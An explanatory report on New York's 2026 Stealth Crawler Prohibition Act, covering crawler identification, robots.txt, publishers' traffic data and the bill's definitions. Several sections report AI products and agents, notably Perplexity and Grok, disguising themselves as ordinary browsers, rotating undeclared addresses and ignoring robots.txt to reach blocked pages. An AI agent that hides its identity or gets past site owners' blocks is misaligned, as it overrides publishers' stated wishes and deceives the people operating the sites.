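# New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

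## The bill in brief, and how crawlers identify themselves

In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, a bill about software that visits news websites. Most of this software consists of crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and keep copies of them. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now use them to gather text for training their models and to look things up for users. News publishers complain that many crawlers hide who sent them, and the bill would require the people who run them to disclose it. It would not ban crawling itself or make anyone pay for it, although the Bloomberg Government headline *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) might suggest a wider prohibition.

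The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), in the text that both houses approved, would require a crawler to disclose its identity and purpose before or when it accesses a "covered news source". This is roughly the website or other service of an outlet that spends a significant amount on original content, updates it at least monthly and has at least 1,000 monthly users in New York. The disclosure would have to name the software, its version and the company behind it, and list every use that the content could serve. A crawler that leaves any of this out is a "stealth crawler". Its operator, the individual or business that deploys it, would break the law by using it in a way that burdens the outlet's operation or causes the outlet economic harm. Only the state attorney general could sue, seeking a court order to stop the violation and penalties of up to $15,000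 a day for each violation. Publishers could obtain a subpoena, even before any lawsuit, ordering a service provider such as an internet access company to identify the suspected violator. The act would take effect on the ninetieth day after it becomes law.

On 13 October 2026 the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to *Web Scraping Digest*, a summary from the law firm ZwillGen (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026). The governor has until 31 December each year to decide on such bills, according to a member's newsletter from the New York State Assembly (2026).

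The word "stealth" suggests deception, which influences the debate. A publishers' trade group's announcement, News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*, describes AI systems that hide their identities to get into news sites secretly. Noble (2026), in *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, an essay for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls them "simply automated tools to access and collect public web data". The bill's definition covers both descriptions because it depends only on whether the crawler made the required disclosures, not on whether anyone intended to deceive. It includes a program that poses as a human reader as well as one that gives its name but omits its version number. How well a publisher can tell the two apart depends on what its web server can detect about visitors, which is less than most people assume.

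### One page request

Suppose a program wants a story about a school budget from a local newspaper's site. It looks up the site's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and gets back an IP address, the number that marks a machine's place on the network. It opens a connection to the machine at that address and sends a few lines of text. Shortened a little, they look like this:

```
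GET /local/school-budget HTTP/1.1
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7)
  ... Chrome/131.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Accept: text/html
Accept-Language: en-US
```

The first line requests the page. The others are headers, short notes that help the server handle the request. "Accept" gives the format the program can read, and "Accept-Language" gives the preferred language. A browser often adds a cookie that the site set on an earlier visit, or the address of the page where the reader clicked a link. The "User-Agent" header holds the user-agent string, in which the program names itself. The server sends back the story and usually records the time, the page, the visitor's IP address and the user-agent string in its log. That log is most of the evidence a publisher has about who has been reading the site.

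The IP address is the harder of the two to fake, because the server sends the page to that address and a program that forged it would never receive the page. But anyone can rent a machine in a data centre, or route requests through a proxy or VPN (services that pass traffic along under their own addresses), and the newspaper then sees only the go-between's address. Even a genuine address leads only to the company that assigned it. That company may know which customer was using the address at the time, which is why the bill provides for subpoenas to service providers.

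Headers are another matter, because the program that sends them also writes them. OpenAI documents the strings its crawlers send, and the one for its search crawler makes the difficulty plain when it stands next to the string of an ordinary browser:

```
Chrome on a Mac
Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7)
  ... Chrome/131.0.0.0 Safari/537.36

OpenAI's search crawler
Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7)
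  ... Chrome/131.0.0.0 Safari/537.36; compatible; OAI-SearchBot/1.4;
```

(The dots replace text, identical in both strings, that names the engine a browser uses to draw pages. The crawler's string then ends with the address of a page on OpenAI's site that describes the bot.) The two strings are the same up to the semicolon before "compatible". Only the label at the end identifies the second visitor as a crawler, and if OpenAI deleted it, the newspaper's server would receive exactly Chrome's string. In most programming tools, the user-agent string is a setting that one line of code can change, and nothing in the web's basic protocol checks whether the string is accurate.

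Software has been sending false identification in the User-Agent header for about thirty years. Nearly every browser's string starts with "Mozilla", a nickname for the Netscape browser of the 1990s, because rival browsers copied the word to get pages that sites were sending only to Netscape.

A server can check the string if the crawler's operator helps. OpenAI publishes a list of the IP addresses that each of its crawlers uses, and Google's addresses can also be checked, as the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026) notes. When a request arrives under the name of GPTBot, the crawler that collects training material for OpenAI, the newspaper can compare the request's address with OpenAI's list. If the address isn't there, somebody else is probably using GPTBot's name.

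The check works only for operators who want to be recognised, though. A request that carries Chrome's string and comes from an unlisted address could be from a subscriber at home or a crawler behind a proxy, and there is no list of subscribers' home addresses to compare it with. The publisher has to judge by behaviour, such as how fast the requests come, whether the visitor runs the programs embedded in the page as a browser would, and whether a dozen addresses are working through the archive in order. A crawler's operator can disguise much of that too, for instance by spreading the requests over many addresses. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) gives this hiding as one reason why many sites use outside services to block unwanted traffic. Those services are useful, but they infer who is visiting, and a wrong inference can lock out a paying reader.

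### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Publishers do have a standard way to tell crawlers what they may fetch. It is a plain text file named robots.txt, which a site keeps in a fixed place where every crawler knows to look. The convention is three decades old and became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*. A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but keep its stories out of OpenAI's training data could write:

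```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. A well-behaved crawler fetches this file first, looks for its own name and follows the lines beneath it. The server supplies the file but does not enforce it. If the crawler then requests a forbidden story, the server will deliver it like any other page unless the publisher has separately configured the server to block the request.

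The notice also identifies crawlers by name, so, like the user-agent string, it depends on crawlers giving their real names. A site can write one rule for all crawlers, but a rule for GPTBot applies only to the crawler that uses that name. A program posing as Chrome has no entry of its own in the file and probably never opens it.

Unlike robots.txt, the filtering services sold by companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai can block a crawler. OpenAI's advice to advertisers whose sites its crawlers fail to reach treats the two as separate layers. The filtering services sit between a site and its visitors and can refuse a request before it reaches the newspaper's server, but they have to recognise a crawler to refuse it. The publisher therefore still relies on the user-agent string, the IP address and guesswork.

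Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt therefore depends on its operator's policy. Anthropic commits to following the file and not bypassing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. It also supports "Crawl-delay", an unofficial line that sites can add to the file to ask a crawler to slow down. OpenAI makes a similar commitment for its search crawler. Companies can change these commitments. PPC Land reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the commitment to follow robots.txt for ChatGPT-User, the program that opens a web page when a user's question to ChatGPT requires it. The reasoning was that a fetch started by a user is not automated crawling. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to such visits.

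### Four reasons for a visit

That revision turned on what a visit is for, and purpose is the second thing the bill would make crawlers disclose. The large AI companies already divide their traffic by purpose to some extent and give each kind of visitor its own name. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts the crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic like this:

| Purpose of the visit | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
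| Gathering training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page to answer a user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

A training crawler collects text in bulk, and that text may help train a model that never refers anyone to the newspaper. A search crawler also reads widely, but to build an index, the catalogue from which a search tool picks its results, and those results can send readers back to the newspaper. The programs in the last row visit only when a person asks something, and they fetch what is needed to answer. All three send the newspaper's server the same kind of request for the same story.

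AI agents add a fourth reason. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task for its user, such as comparing subscription offers or collecting a month's coverage of a trial, and it may visit many sites to do so. An agent that operates an ordinary browser will send that browser's string unless its maker arranges otherwise. The distinction between a crawler and a reader is less clear in this case, because a person wanted those pages and had software open them. The bill nonetheless names AI agents in its definition of a crawler.

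The names are less informative than the table suggests. OpenAI says it may crawl a site once and use the results for both training and search if the site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. The site's log then shows only one name for both uses. Cloudflare has complained about Google to Britain's competition regulator, and considers Google's approach with Googlebot less transparent than Anthropic's three separate bots. Even a truthful name can therefore leave a publisher unsure how a story will be used. The bill would require a list of uses, which a name alone can't provide.

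Publishers care about the difference first of all because blocking some crawlers can lose them readers. Blocking GPTBot signals that a site's content should stay out of training. Blocking OAI-SearchBot removes the site from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from plain navigational links. Blocking Claude-User may make a site less visible when people ask Claude to look something up, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*. PPC Land cites an April 2026 study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. An earlier estimate was 23.1% of monthly visits, so the figure is not settled. Still, the loss showed up in data on human browsing, which suggests that some of the blocked crawlers had been bringing in people. A publisher that objects to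 training but wants those readers needs to tell crawlers apart, and it can't when they don't identify themselves.

Publishers face the same problem with licensing. A newspaper can't negotiate with a company it can't identify, and it can't set a sensible price without knowing whether the buyer wants to train a model on the archive or quote two sentences in a search result. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has offered a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access, but a site has to know whom to bill. Tim Kennedy, president of Advance Media New York, which publishes The Post-Standard in Syracuse, described the publishers' request in Government Technology's *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites* as "a basic level of transparency" about who is behind a bot and how they plan to use the content.

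Stealth crawlers can also distort the visitor counts that news sites use to sell advertising. Advertisers pay to reach people, and a site can easily subtract declared crawlers from its count. But a crawler that sends Chrome's user-agent string and runs the page's scripts can pass for a reader, which inflates the audience and lowers the share of counted visitors who respond to an advertisement. New York news organisations that backed the bill told reporters that more than half of the traffic at some news sites is not human, so advertisers will want to know how publishers count their human visitors.

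## How much hidden crawling news sites face, and what it costs them

A crawler that hides well looks like a reader in a site's log, so nobody can count hidden crawlers directly. The evidence for the bill comes from companies that count the bots they can recognise, and from tests in which someone asks an AI product to visit a website and then checks the site's log. Many of these companies sell services for dealing with bots. TollBit, which publishes the most quoted figures on news sites, runs a paywall for bots and licenses publishers' content to AI companies, according to the product list beside its *State of the Bots* (2026). Cloudflare, DataDome and Thales sell bot-blocking. Some of the evidence also comes from university researchers, whose results are more mixed.

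### How a crawler passes for a reader

A crawler that copies a browser's user-agent string and spreads its requests over many addresses can still stand out if those addresses belong to data centres, because readers rarely connect from them. Some operators therefore rent residential proxies, which route requests through the internet connections of real homes. Others run a full browser on a remote server, so that the page's scripts run as they would on a reader's laptop. A crawler can also falsely report that it came from a Google search.

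AI companies can buy all of this from specialists. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) describes nearly 40 scraping vendors, some of which charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages. TollBit bought top-tier subscriptions to several such services, tried them on 30 well-known publishers' sites, and then ran them against its own server to read the logs. None of the tools opened robots.txt before fetching the page, and all of them sent a current Chrome user-agent string. One used at least ten IP addresses within a single second. Some retrieved the full text of paywalled articles. The scrapers failed completely in three cases, where the publisher's server withheld the article instead of sending it and hiding it in the browser. The test is good evidence that anyone can buy tools that disguise a crawler, but it doesn't measure how often they are used on New York newspapers.

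Websites can sometimes detect a disguised crawler by how it opens an encrypted connection. PPC Land explains that the details of the connection form a kind of fingerprint, so a site can spot a request that claims to be from Chrome but has the fingerprint of a Python script. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent AI tools to decoy websites to collect such fingerprints. Bot-blocking companies sell this kind of detection, and a small newspaper would probably have to buy it.

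### Perplexity, Grok and the test sites

The best-known test came from Cloudflare in August 2025, after customers complained that Perplexity, an AI search engine, was still reading their sites even though they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare reports that it bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. According to Cloudflare, when it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their contents.

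Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came in with the user agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from changing IP addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list. It put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across its whole network, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped, then stopped again when Cloudflare removed that rule and served a block page instead.

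Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken someone else's traffic for Perplexity's. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes a statement in which the company attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, which runs browsers in the cloud, and put its own use of that service at under 45,000 requests a day. The disguised share of Perplexity's requests was between a tenth and a quarter by Cloudflare's numbers and about 0.2% by Perplexity's. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the companies' logs.

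The reply does not explain how Perplexity could describe the contents of the test sites, though, since those domains were new and unlisted. If BrowserBase fetched the pages, it presumably did so at Perplexity's request. Perplexity also defended itself on principle. Its post *Agents or Bots?* (2025) distinguishes AI assistants from the older bots that indexed websites. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt, and that it argued a site should give a bot acting for a person whatever it would give the person. Even if that is right, the argument applies equally to a bot that gives its real name.

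Coverage of the bill has also relied on a much smaller test. PPC Land reports that a single query to Grok, xAI's chatbot, led to 16 requests from 12 addresses "impersonating human browsers". The figures come from DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025). On 6 December 2025 Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, asked Grok to fetch one page from a website set up only for the test. None of the 16 requests included the name Grok or xAI, and some carried the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone. DataDome's table lists 11 addresses, not the 12 given in its text, and six of the 11 belonged to home or mobile internet providers.

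But seven of the requests used the name "Go-http-client", the default for a common programming tool, which anyone reading the log would recognise as a script. The bill would treat all of Grok's requests as stealth crawling because none of them named the company, even though only some posed as a person. DataDome suggests that Grok works this way to get past blocks, but that is a guess.

One prompt on one site is limited evidence, but StackFox (2026), which makes a traffic dashboard, got a similar result in February 2026. When Grok was asked to look at a news site, 30 requests arrived within one second, all with browser user-agent strings. In the same tests, Claude fetched robots.txt and then the page, identifying itself as Claude-User both times.

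For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers planted unique pieces of text on 20 websites and looked for them in the answers of AI systems. When a piece appeared, they could link the AI product to the request that had supplied the text. They then compared the user-agent strings in their logs with those the companies publish. Several visitors identified themselves by name, including DuckDuckGo's DuckAssistBot, two Meta crawlers and PerplexityBot. At least one sent an ordinary Microsoft Edge browser string, with nothing to identify it as a crawler.

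AI products evidently differ a lot in how openly they crawl, so a single figure for all of them is hard to interpret. For example, DataDome estimates that 80% of AI agents do not declare themselves properly, according to PPC Land. That estimate covers commercial websites in general and depends on what DataDome counts as a proper declaration.

### Is half the traffic non-human?

New York publishers claim that most of the traffic at some news sites is not human, according to CNHI, itself a newspaper chain. CNHI did not name the sites or explain how the traffic was counted. The News/Media Alliance claims more broadly that researchers now find more bots than humans on the internet. It makes this claim on its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*, a campaign page for a similar federal bill.

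Figures of that size do exist for the web as a whole. Chang (2026), a vice president at Thales, puts bots at 53% of internet traffic. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, shared a figure of 57.5%, which counts only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure (Digital Applied, 2026). Across all requests, Cloudflare's figure for bots was about 35% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The two Cloudflare figures are compatible because a reader who opens a story also requests its photographs, scripts and advertisements, perhaps dozens of files, while a crawler often takes only the text.

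So the publishers' claim is plausible if they are counting pages, but it is weak evidence of hidden crawling. It combines hidden bots with bots that identify themselves, and AI companies' bots with others, such as those from search engines and services that check whether a site is online. Digital Applied reports that AI crawlers and AI search bots made up 26.7% of the bot traffic that Cloudflare had verified in May 2026. *2025 Year In Review*, from Dark Visitors, a company that tracks bots for website owners, puts bots at about 40% of traffic and AI bots at 29% of that, or roughly 12% of all traffic.

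TollBit's numbers are more useful here because they cover publishers and count only AI bots. At the start of 2025, TollBit saw one AI visit for every 200 human visits. The ratio rose to one for every 50 by the second quarter and one for every 31 by the fourth, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*. AI bots therefore made about 3% of visits in the fourth quarter. This is a minimum, because TollBit counts crawlers that pass for readers as human.

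Results also depend on each company's customers. TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 covered 3,906 publishers and found four times as many AI scrapes on the median European site as on the median North American one. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that neither Cloudflare nor DataDome saw the same gap in its own data. Segura told Digiday that some publishers got about one AI visit for every ten human ones.

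The trend in hidden crawling is clearer than its current level. Fortune (2026) reports that traffic from AI agents grew 7,851% in a year, according to the security firm HUMAN Security. Growth that fast is possible only from a very small base, and training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. But agents that operate ordinary browsers are among the hardest visitors to tell from people, so the hidden share may well be growing.

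Broadcasters and newspapers also say that bots overwhelm them with "millions of bot hits each day". The phrase appears in the News/Media Alliance announcement, and Radio Ink's *New York Passes Bill Protecting Broadcasters From AI Bots* repeats the claim and adds that the bots drive up server costs. Neither gives data or specifies whether the figure is for one outlet or for all of them combined.

A million hits a day is about 12 every second. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke University websites over 40 days, or under 100,000 a day across all the sites, including requests from human visitors. A large national news site could easily receive millions of hits a day. A million would be remarkable for a single local station, which could demonstrate it with a few days of server logs.

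### Ignoring robots.txt in the open

Many of the alarming figures about AI crawlers measure how often they ignore sites' instructions, not how often they hide their identity. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the figure was 30%. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User was the worst offender, with 42% of its scrapes on sites that had disallowed it.

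TollBit could single out ChatGPT-User because its requests carried that name. A bot that identifies itself and then ignores robots.txt isn't hidden, and the bill would not make it obey. PPC Land (2026) notes that TollBit also counts every request to a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the operator has said about its policy. OpenAI's documentation included a commitment on robots.txt until December, which was most of that quarter. TollBit's finding is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's test in August, when ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt. OpenAI may have changed the program's behaviour before it changed the documentation, or some of the requests may have come from impostors.

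Kim and colleagues posted three versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each stricter than the last, and left each in place for two weeks. Bots obeyed less as the rules tightened. Bots from companies that help websites rank well in search results were the most obedient, and search engines' own crawlers were among the least obedient. AI assistants and data scrapers fell in between, while AI search crawlers rarely opened the file. Some of the violations came from bots posing as well-behaved crawlers.

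Earlier research is more favourable to the big AI companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another that found moderate compliance. Kim and colleagues describe a small study of seven AI bots. Six followed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file.

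In the Duke logs, bots with a recognisable name made about 42% of the visits. The other 58% came from people and unidentified bots, and the user-agent strings don't show how many visits came from each.

### Server costs

Every request uses some bandwidth and computing power, whether or not the crawler identifies itself. DataDome counted 9 billion requests from Meta's AI bots in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*. Sites can recognise Meta's crawlers by name, so a disclosure law would not by itself reduce that load.

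A publisher can cheaply refuse or slow down a declared crawler by adding one rule to its server that names the crawler. A hidden crawler gives no name to put in such a rule, so the publisher has to buy detection software and pay people to keep it up to date. Tim Kennedy of Advance Media New York lists "added defensive technology" among the costs of bot traffic, and this is the cost that comes from concealment. CNHI's report of the publishers' complaints gives no amounts for defence or bandwidth.

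The costs may not be high everywhere. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User together downloaded about 1.3 gigabytes from the 36 Duke sites in 40 days, less than a typical high-definition film. News sites publish far more often than a university does and probably attract much heavier crawling. Kim and colleagues also cite reports of websites going offline under thousands of download requests from scrapers associated with AI companies. A local newspaper could see as little crawler traffic as the Duke sites did, or enough to take it offline.

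### False audience figures

Concealment matters most for the audience figures that publishers show to advertisers. The advertising industry uses the term "general invalid traffic" for non-human visits that routine filters can recognise. According to PPC Land, DoubleVerify, a company that checks advertising traffic, reported that this category grew 86% in the second half of 2024 and attributed 16% of it to AI bots such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which identify themselves.

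A news site's audience figures can include bots that pass as human readers. DataDome (2026) describes a wave of visits to a shop's website that appeared to come from links in ChatGPT. The bots used home internet providers such as Comcast and Verizon to look like real visitors, and one of them opened 109 product pages in five seconds. On a news site, the same behaviour could have added 109 page views to the audience figures.

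DataDome found one AI visit for every ten human visits at some of the publishers it looked at. If all of those AI visitors posed as readers, such a site would overstate its audience by 10%. The real error is probably smaller, because many AI bots declare themselves. If all of them did, most of this harm would disappear.

### Readers lost to AI answers

Publishers worry most about losing search traffic, the problem least connected to disguised crawling. British digital publishers' revenue fell 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026, and their trade association blamed steep declines in visits from search, according to The Media Leader. People click fewer links when an AI summary appears above the search results, and Google can build such a summary from pages that Googlebot collected under its own name.

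AI chatbots send few readers to make up for this. In TollBit's data for the end of 2025, AI tools supplied about 0.12% of publishers' referrals, compared with roughly 80% from Google. Click-through from AI tools fell from 0.8% to 0.27% between the second and fourth quarters. Knowing who runs a crawler evidently doesn't bring readers back, since even publishers with licensing deals, who know which company is using their stories, saw their rate fall from 8.8% at the start of 2025 to 1.33% at the end.

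Disclosure could still help indirectly, by letting a publisher refuse a crawler or charge it for access. But an AI company can often get the same information elsewhere. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's undeclared crawler, Perplexity put together a less specific answer from other websites. Some scrapers copy Google's search results without visiting the publisher's server, so the publisher's logs would not show them. Reddit, which is suing Perplexity and three scraping-related companies, says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could see, and that Perplexity reproduced the contents within hours.

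### What happened to publishers that blocked

News sites may lose visits by blocking AI crawlers. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), a Rutgers–Wharton study, estimated this loss from visits to news sites before and after they blocked the crawlers in robots.txt. Both the 23% loss and the later figure of 7% come from this study.

The first version, from December 2025, followed 30 large publishers, including CNN and The New York Times, as they began to block OpenAI's crawlers from mid-2023 onwards. For each month, Zhao and Berman compared publishers that had already blocked the crawlers with those that would do so later. By this comparison, monthly visits fell by 23.1% after a block. Because the traffic data might have included bots, they repeated the analysis using the research firm Comscore's records of desktop browsing by a panel of American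 households, and found a fall of 13.9%.

About 80% of the publishers blocked at some point, so the comparison group of publishers that had yet to block kept shrinking, and one or two large sites with an unusual month could change the result. The revised version of April 2026 added publishers that never blocked to the comparison group, counted visits by the week, and used only data from before May 2024, when Google introduced its AI Overviews. The estimated loss was about 7% within six weeks. It is hard to tell how much each change affected the estimate, but the broader comparison group is a good reason to prefer the newer figure.

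Even the 7% figure is uncertain. Visits also fell in the household panel, but that estimate is imprecise and is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller sites showed no fall. In the paper's first version, mid-sized publishers that blocked crawlers appeared to gain around 60% in human visits, which is hard to believe and suggests that the panel data are noisy for such sites.

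It is also unclear why blocking would reduce visits so much. If AI tools supplied only 0.12% of referrals in late 2025, lost clicks from chatbots in 2023 can hardly account for 7% of all traffic. Zhao and Berman suggest that a publisher that blocks may appear less often in AI answers, so fewer people think of it. That is possible, but six weeks seems fast. They also checked whether the publishers had blocked search engines at the same time, which could have explained the drop, and found that they had not.

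The blocks in this study could stop only crawlers that identified themselves and obeyed robots.txt, so the results don't show the effect of stopping hidden ones. They are more relevant to how publishers might use the disclosures the bill requires. A local newspaper that learned the names of twenty new crawlers would have to decide which to block, and Zhao and Berman found no loss of visits among smaller sites that blocked crawlers.

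## Which software, operators and news outlets the bill covers

Section 1751 of the bill defines the software that must identify itself ("crawler"), the news outlets entitled to that information ("covered news source") and the people who face penalties if the software doesn't identify itself ("operator"). The definitions are broad, and many of the objections to the bill stem from them.

### Is a web browser a crawler?

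The bill, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a crawler as "software that retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses a website" or another internet source. Its examples include spiders and bots, but also a "client", a "user agent" and an "AI agent". *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, objects that the definition covers "any automated tool" that accesses a website. The wording is broader than that, because it doesn't require the software to run automatically.

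Taken literally, the bill covers Chrome. A browser is software that retrieves websites by requesting pages from a server, and engineers call it a client or user agent. Chrome's User-Agent header gives a product and a version, but not Google's name or what the reader might do with the story. On this reading, a subscriber who opens the local paper's site has deployed a stealth crawler. The subscriber would break the law only if the visit burdened the site or caused the outlet economic harm, which is hard to imagine for one reader, although an ad blocker does cost the paper a little revenue.

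A court would probably not read the bill that broadly. Judges tend to interpret a word in a list by the words around it, and "client" appears between "fetcher" and "bot". They also avoid results that a legislature can't have wanted. But the drafters put "including but not limited to" before the list, and a narrow reading would have to disregard that phrase. The attorney general, who alone could sue, has no obvious reason to pursue newspaper readers.

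The uncertainty in the definition matters more for software that is partly a browser and partly a bot. A news app may download headlines overnight, and a browser with a built-in AI agent may open pages while its user does something else. Adding "automatically" would exclude ordinary browsing, but a court would still have to decide how much of a visit the software can handle by itself before the visit counts as automatic.

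### Four tests for a news outlet

An outlet has to meet all four of the bill's tests to be a covered news source:

1. It informs the public in a way comparable to newspapers, broadcasters or magazines.
2. It makes a "substantial expenditure of labor, skill, and money" on its content, including by engaging people to produce original material through work such as interviews, research or testing.
3. It publishes or updates content at least monthly and has a process for correcting errors.
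4. It reaches at least 1,000 people in New York each month, whether they watch, listen, read or subscribe.

The Post-Standard would easily qualify. A magazine that reviews vacuum cleaners probably would too, because testing is a listed activity and the subject only has to be of interest or use to the public. A site that publishes machine-written stories and employs no reporters would probably fail the spending test, though its owner could argue that "including by" makes human work an example rather than a condition. A one-person newsletter about a town council is harder to classify. It does original reporting and may have enough subscribers, but the bill gives no figure for "substantial", and a writer who works unpaid in the evenings may put in plenty of labor but hardly any money.

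NetChoice objects that these terms are subjective, so companies would have to choose between doing more than the law requires and risking liability they can't predict. Martinez and colleagues, lawyers at ZwillGen, also expect that companies will need to do some analysis to work out which organisations the bill covers. Outsiders can't complete that analysis, because only the outlet knows how many users it has in New York, and even its count may be inaccurate if crawlers are passing as readers.

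An operator doesn't have to sort websites into news and non-news if its crawler identifies itself everywhere. A crawler normally sends the same user-agent string to every site, so giving the company's name to all of them takes about as much work as giving it only to newspapers. This works well for a company that doesn't mind being known, but not for an operator with a reason to stay anonymous on other sites. It also helps less with the required list of uses, because crawlers have no standard way to send one.

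The bill would let the owner of one or more covered news sources, which it calls a "journalism provider", request a subpoena. The owner can be any "person", a term that includes government bodies, so a public university that runs a radio station could qualify.

### Outlets and companies outside New York

The bill covers news outlets with an audience in New York, although the News/Media Alliance's announcement described it as protecting "New York News Sites". As Martinez and colleagues point out, an outlet doesn't need to have its headquarters in the state. The audience threshold is a thousand people, or roughly one in every 20,000 New Yorkers, so most large US newspapers and many foreign ones would meet it. A weekly in the Adirondacks with 800 readers would be too small.

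The definition of an operator has no geographical limit either. A company in Texas could violate the New York statute by sending a crawler from a data centre in Virginia to a newspaper in Ohio, if the paper had the required thousand New York readers. The attorney general would still have to persuade a New York court that it had jurisdiction over the company, and would struggle to collect a penalty from an operator abroad with no American assets. The wide reach makes sense because companies could otherwise avoid the law by moving their servers. But New York would also be setting rules for a great deal of traffic between other states, which gives opponents a constitutional argument.

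### What changed between April and May

Senator Michael Gianaris's bill of 16 April, as the New York State Senate first printed it, covered the website of "any print or digital publication or service". It did not mention broadcasters, though a television station could have argued that its site was a digital publication. The Assembly's bill of 8 May, which the New York State Senate also publishes, added television, radio, network, cable and satellite services. It also extended protection beyond an outlet's website to "any other relevant source", which could include a podcast feed or a live stream. The Senate amended its bill on 12 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *S 9934*, and adopted the same wording.

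In a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government, David Donovan, president of the New York State Broadcasters Association, said broadcasters' websites and digital platforms were "besieged by numerous bots", some of which announce themselves. In the News/Media Alliance announcement, he also praised the bill for stopping stealth crawlers from taking broadcasters' news "without permission or payment". That goes further than the bill's text, which would require neither from a crawler that made the required disclosures.

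The new wording also changed who could be liable. The April bill applied to "any person", which included corporations, trusts and government agencies. The version that passed applies to an "operator", meaning an individual, partnership, association, firm or business entity, or any of its members, affiliates, subsidiaries or beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it). This definition doesn't list government bodies, so a police department that monitored local news with a disguised crawler would face no penalty. It doesn't name corporations either, but a commercial corporation is plainly a business entity.

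The bill includes affiliates and owners, which makes it harder for a company to put its crawler in a shell company and disclaim responsibility. The wording could even describe a passive investor in an AI start-up, but someone who only owned shares would probably not be liable, because the violation is deploying a stealth crawler.

The bill doesn't define "deploy", which could matter a great deal because AI companies can buy pages from scraping vendors instead of crawling for themselves. In Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?*, Lindsay Van Kirk of the magazine publisher People Inc. describes finding the publisher's content in applications it has no relationship with. A vendor that fetches such content deploys a crawler. An AI company that gives the vendor a list of web addresses and pays for the results might also be deploying one, or it might be only a customer, which is not an affiliate.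 If a court decided it was only a customer, the AI company would escape liability, and the publisher might learn only the vendor's name.

### AI companies, search engines and security scanners

The bill would clearly cover OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, because OpenAI is a business entity. GPTBot would have to make the disclosures whenever it visited a covered news source. It already identifies itself by name, so any dispute would be about whether it discloses enough.

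The bill also covers search engines' crawlers, since its definition includes software that "indexes" a site. It has no exemption for search, even though publishers depend on search for readers. NetChoice lists search indexing among the useful services that the bill would "sweep in", together with price comparison, security scanning, link previews, accessibility tools and archiving, and argues that none of these has anything to do with training AI. Search is no longer entirely separate from training, because an AI company can use one crawl for both, as OpenAI says it may. Googlebot already identifies itself, so Google's main new duty would be to list the uses of what it collects. If Google left one out, the attorney general would have trouble showing that ordinary search results harm a newspaper, since they send it readers. It would be easier to show harm from AI summaries that keep readers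 on Google's page.

The price-comparison example is weaker. NetChoice is right that such a tool is a crawler under the bill, but a crawler must disclose information only when it visits a covered news source. A tool that compares television prices at shops does not have to comply, while one that compares newspaper subscriptions would have to, and could do so by giving its name and purpose.

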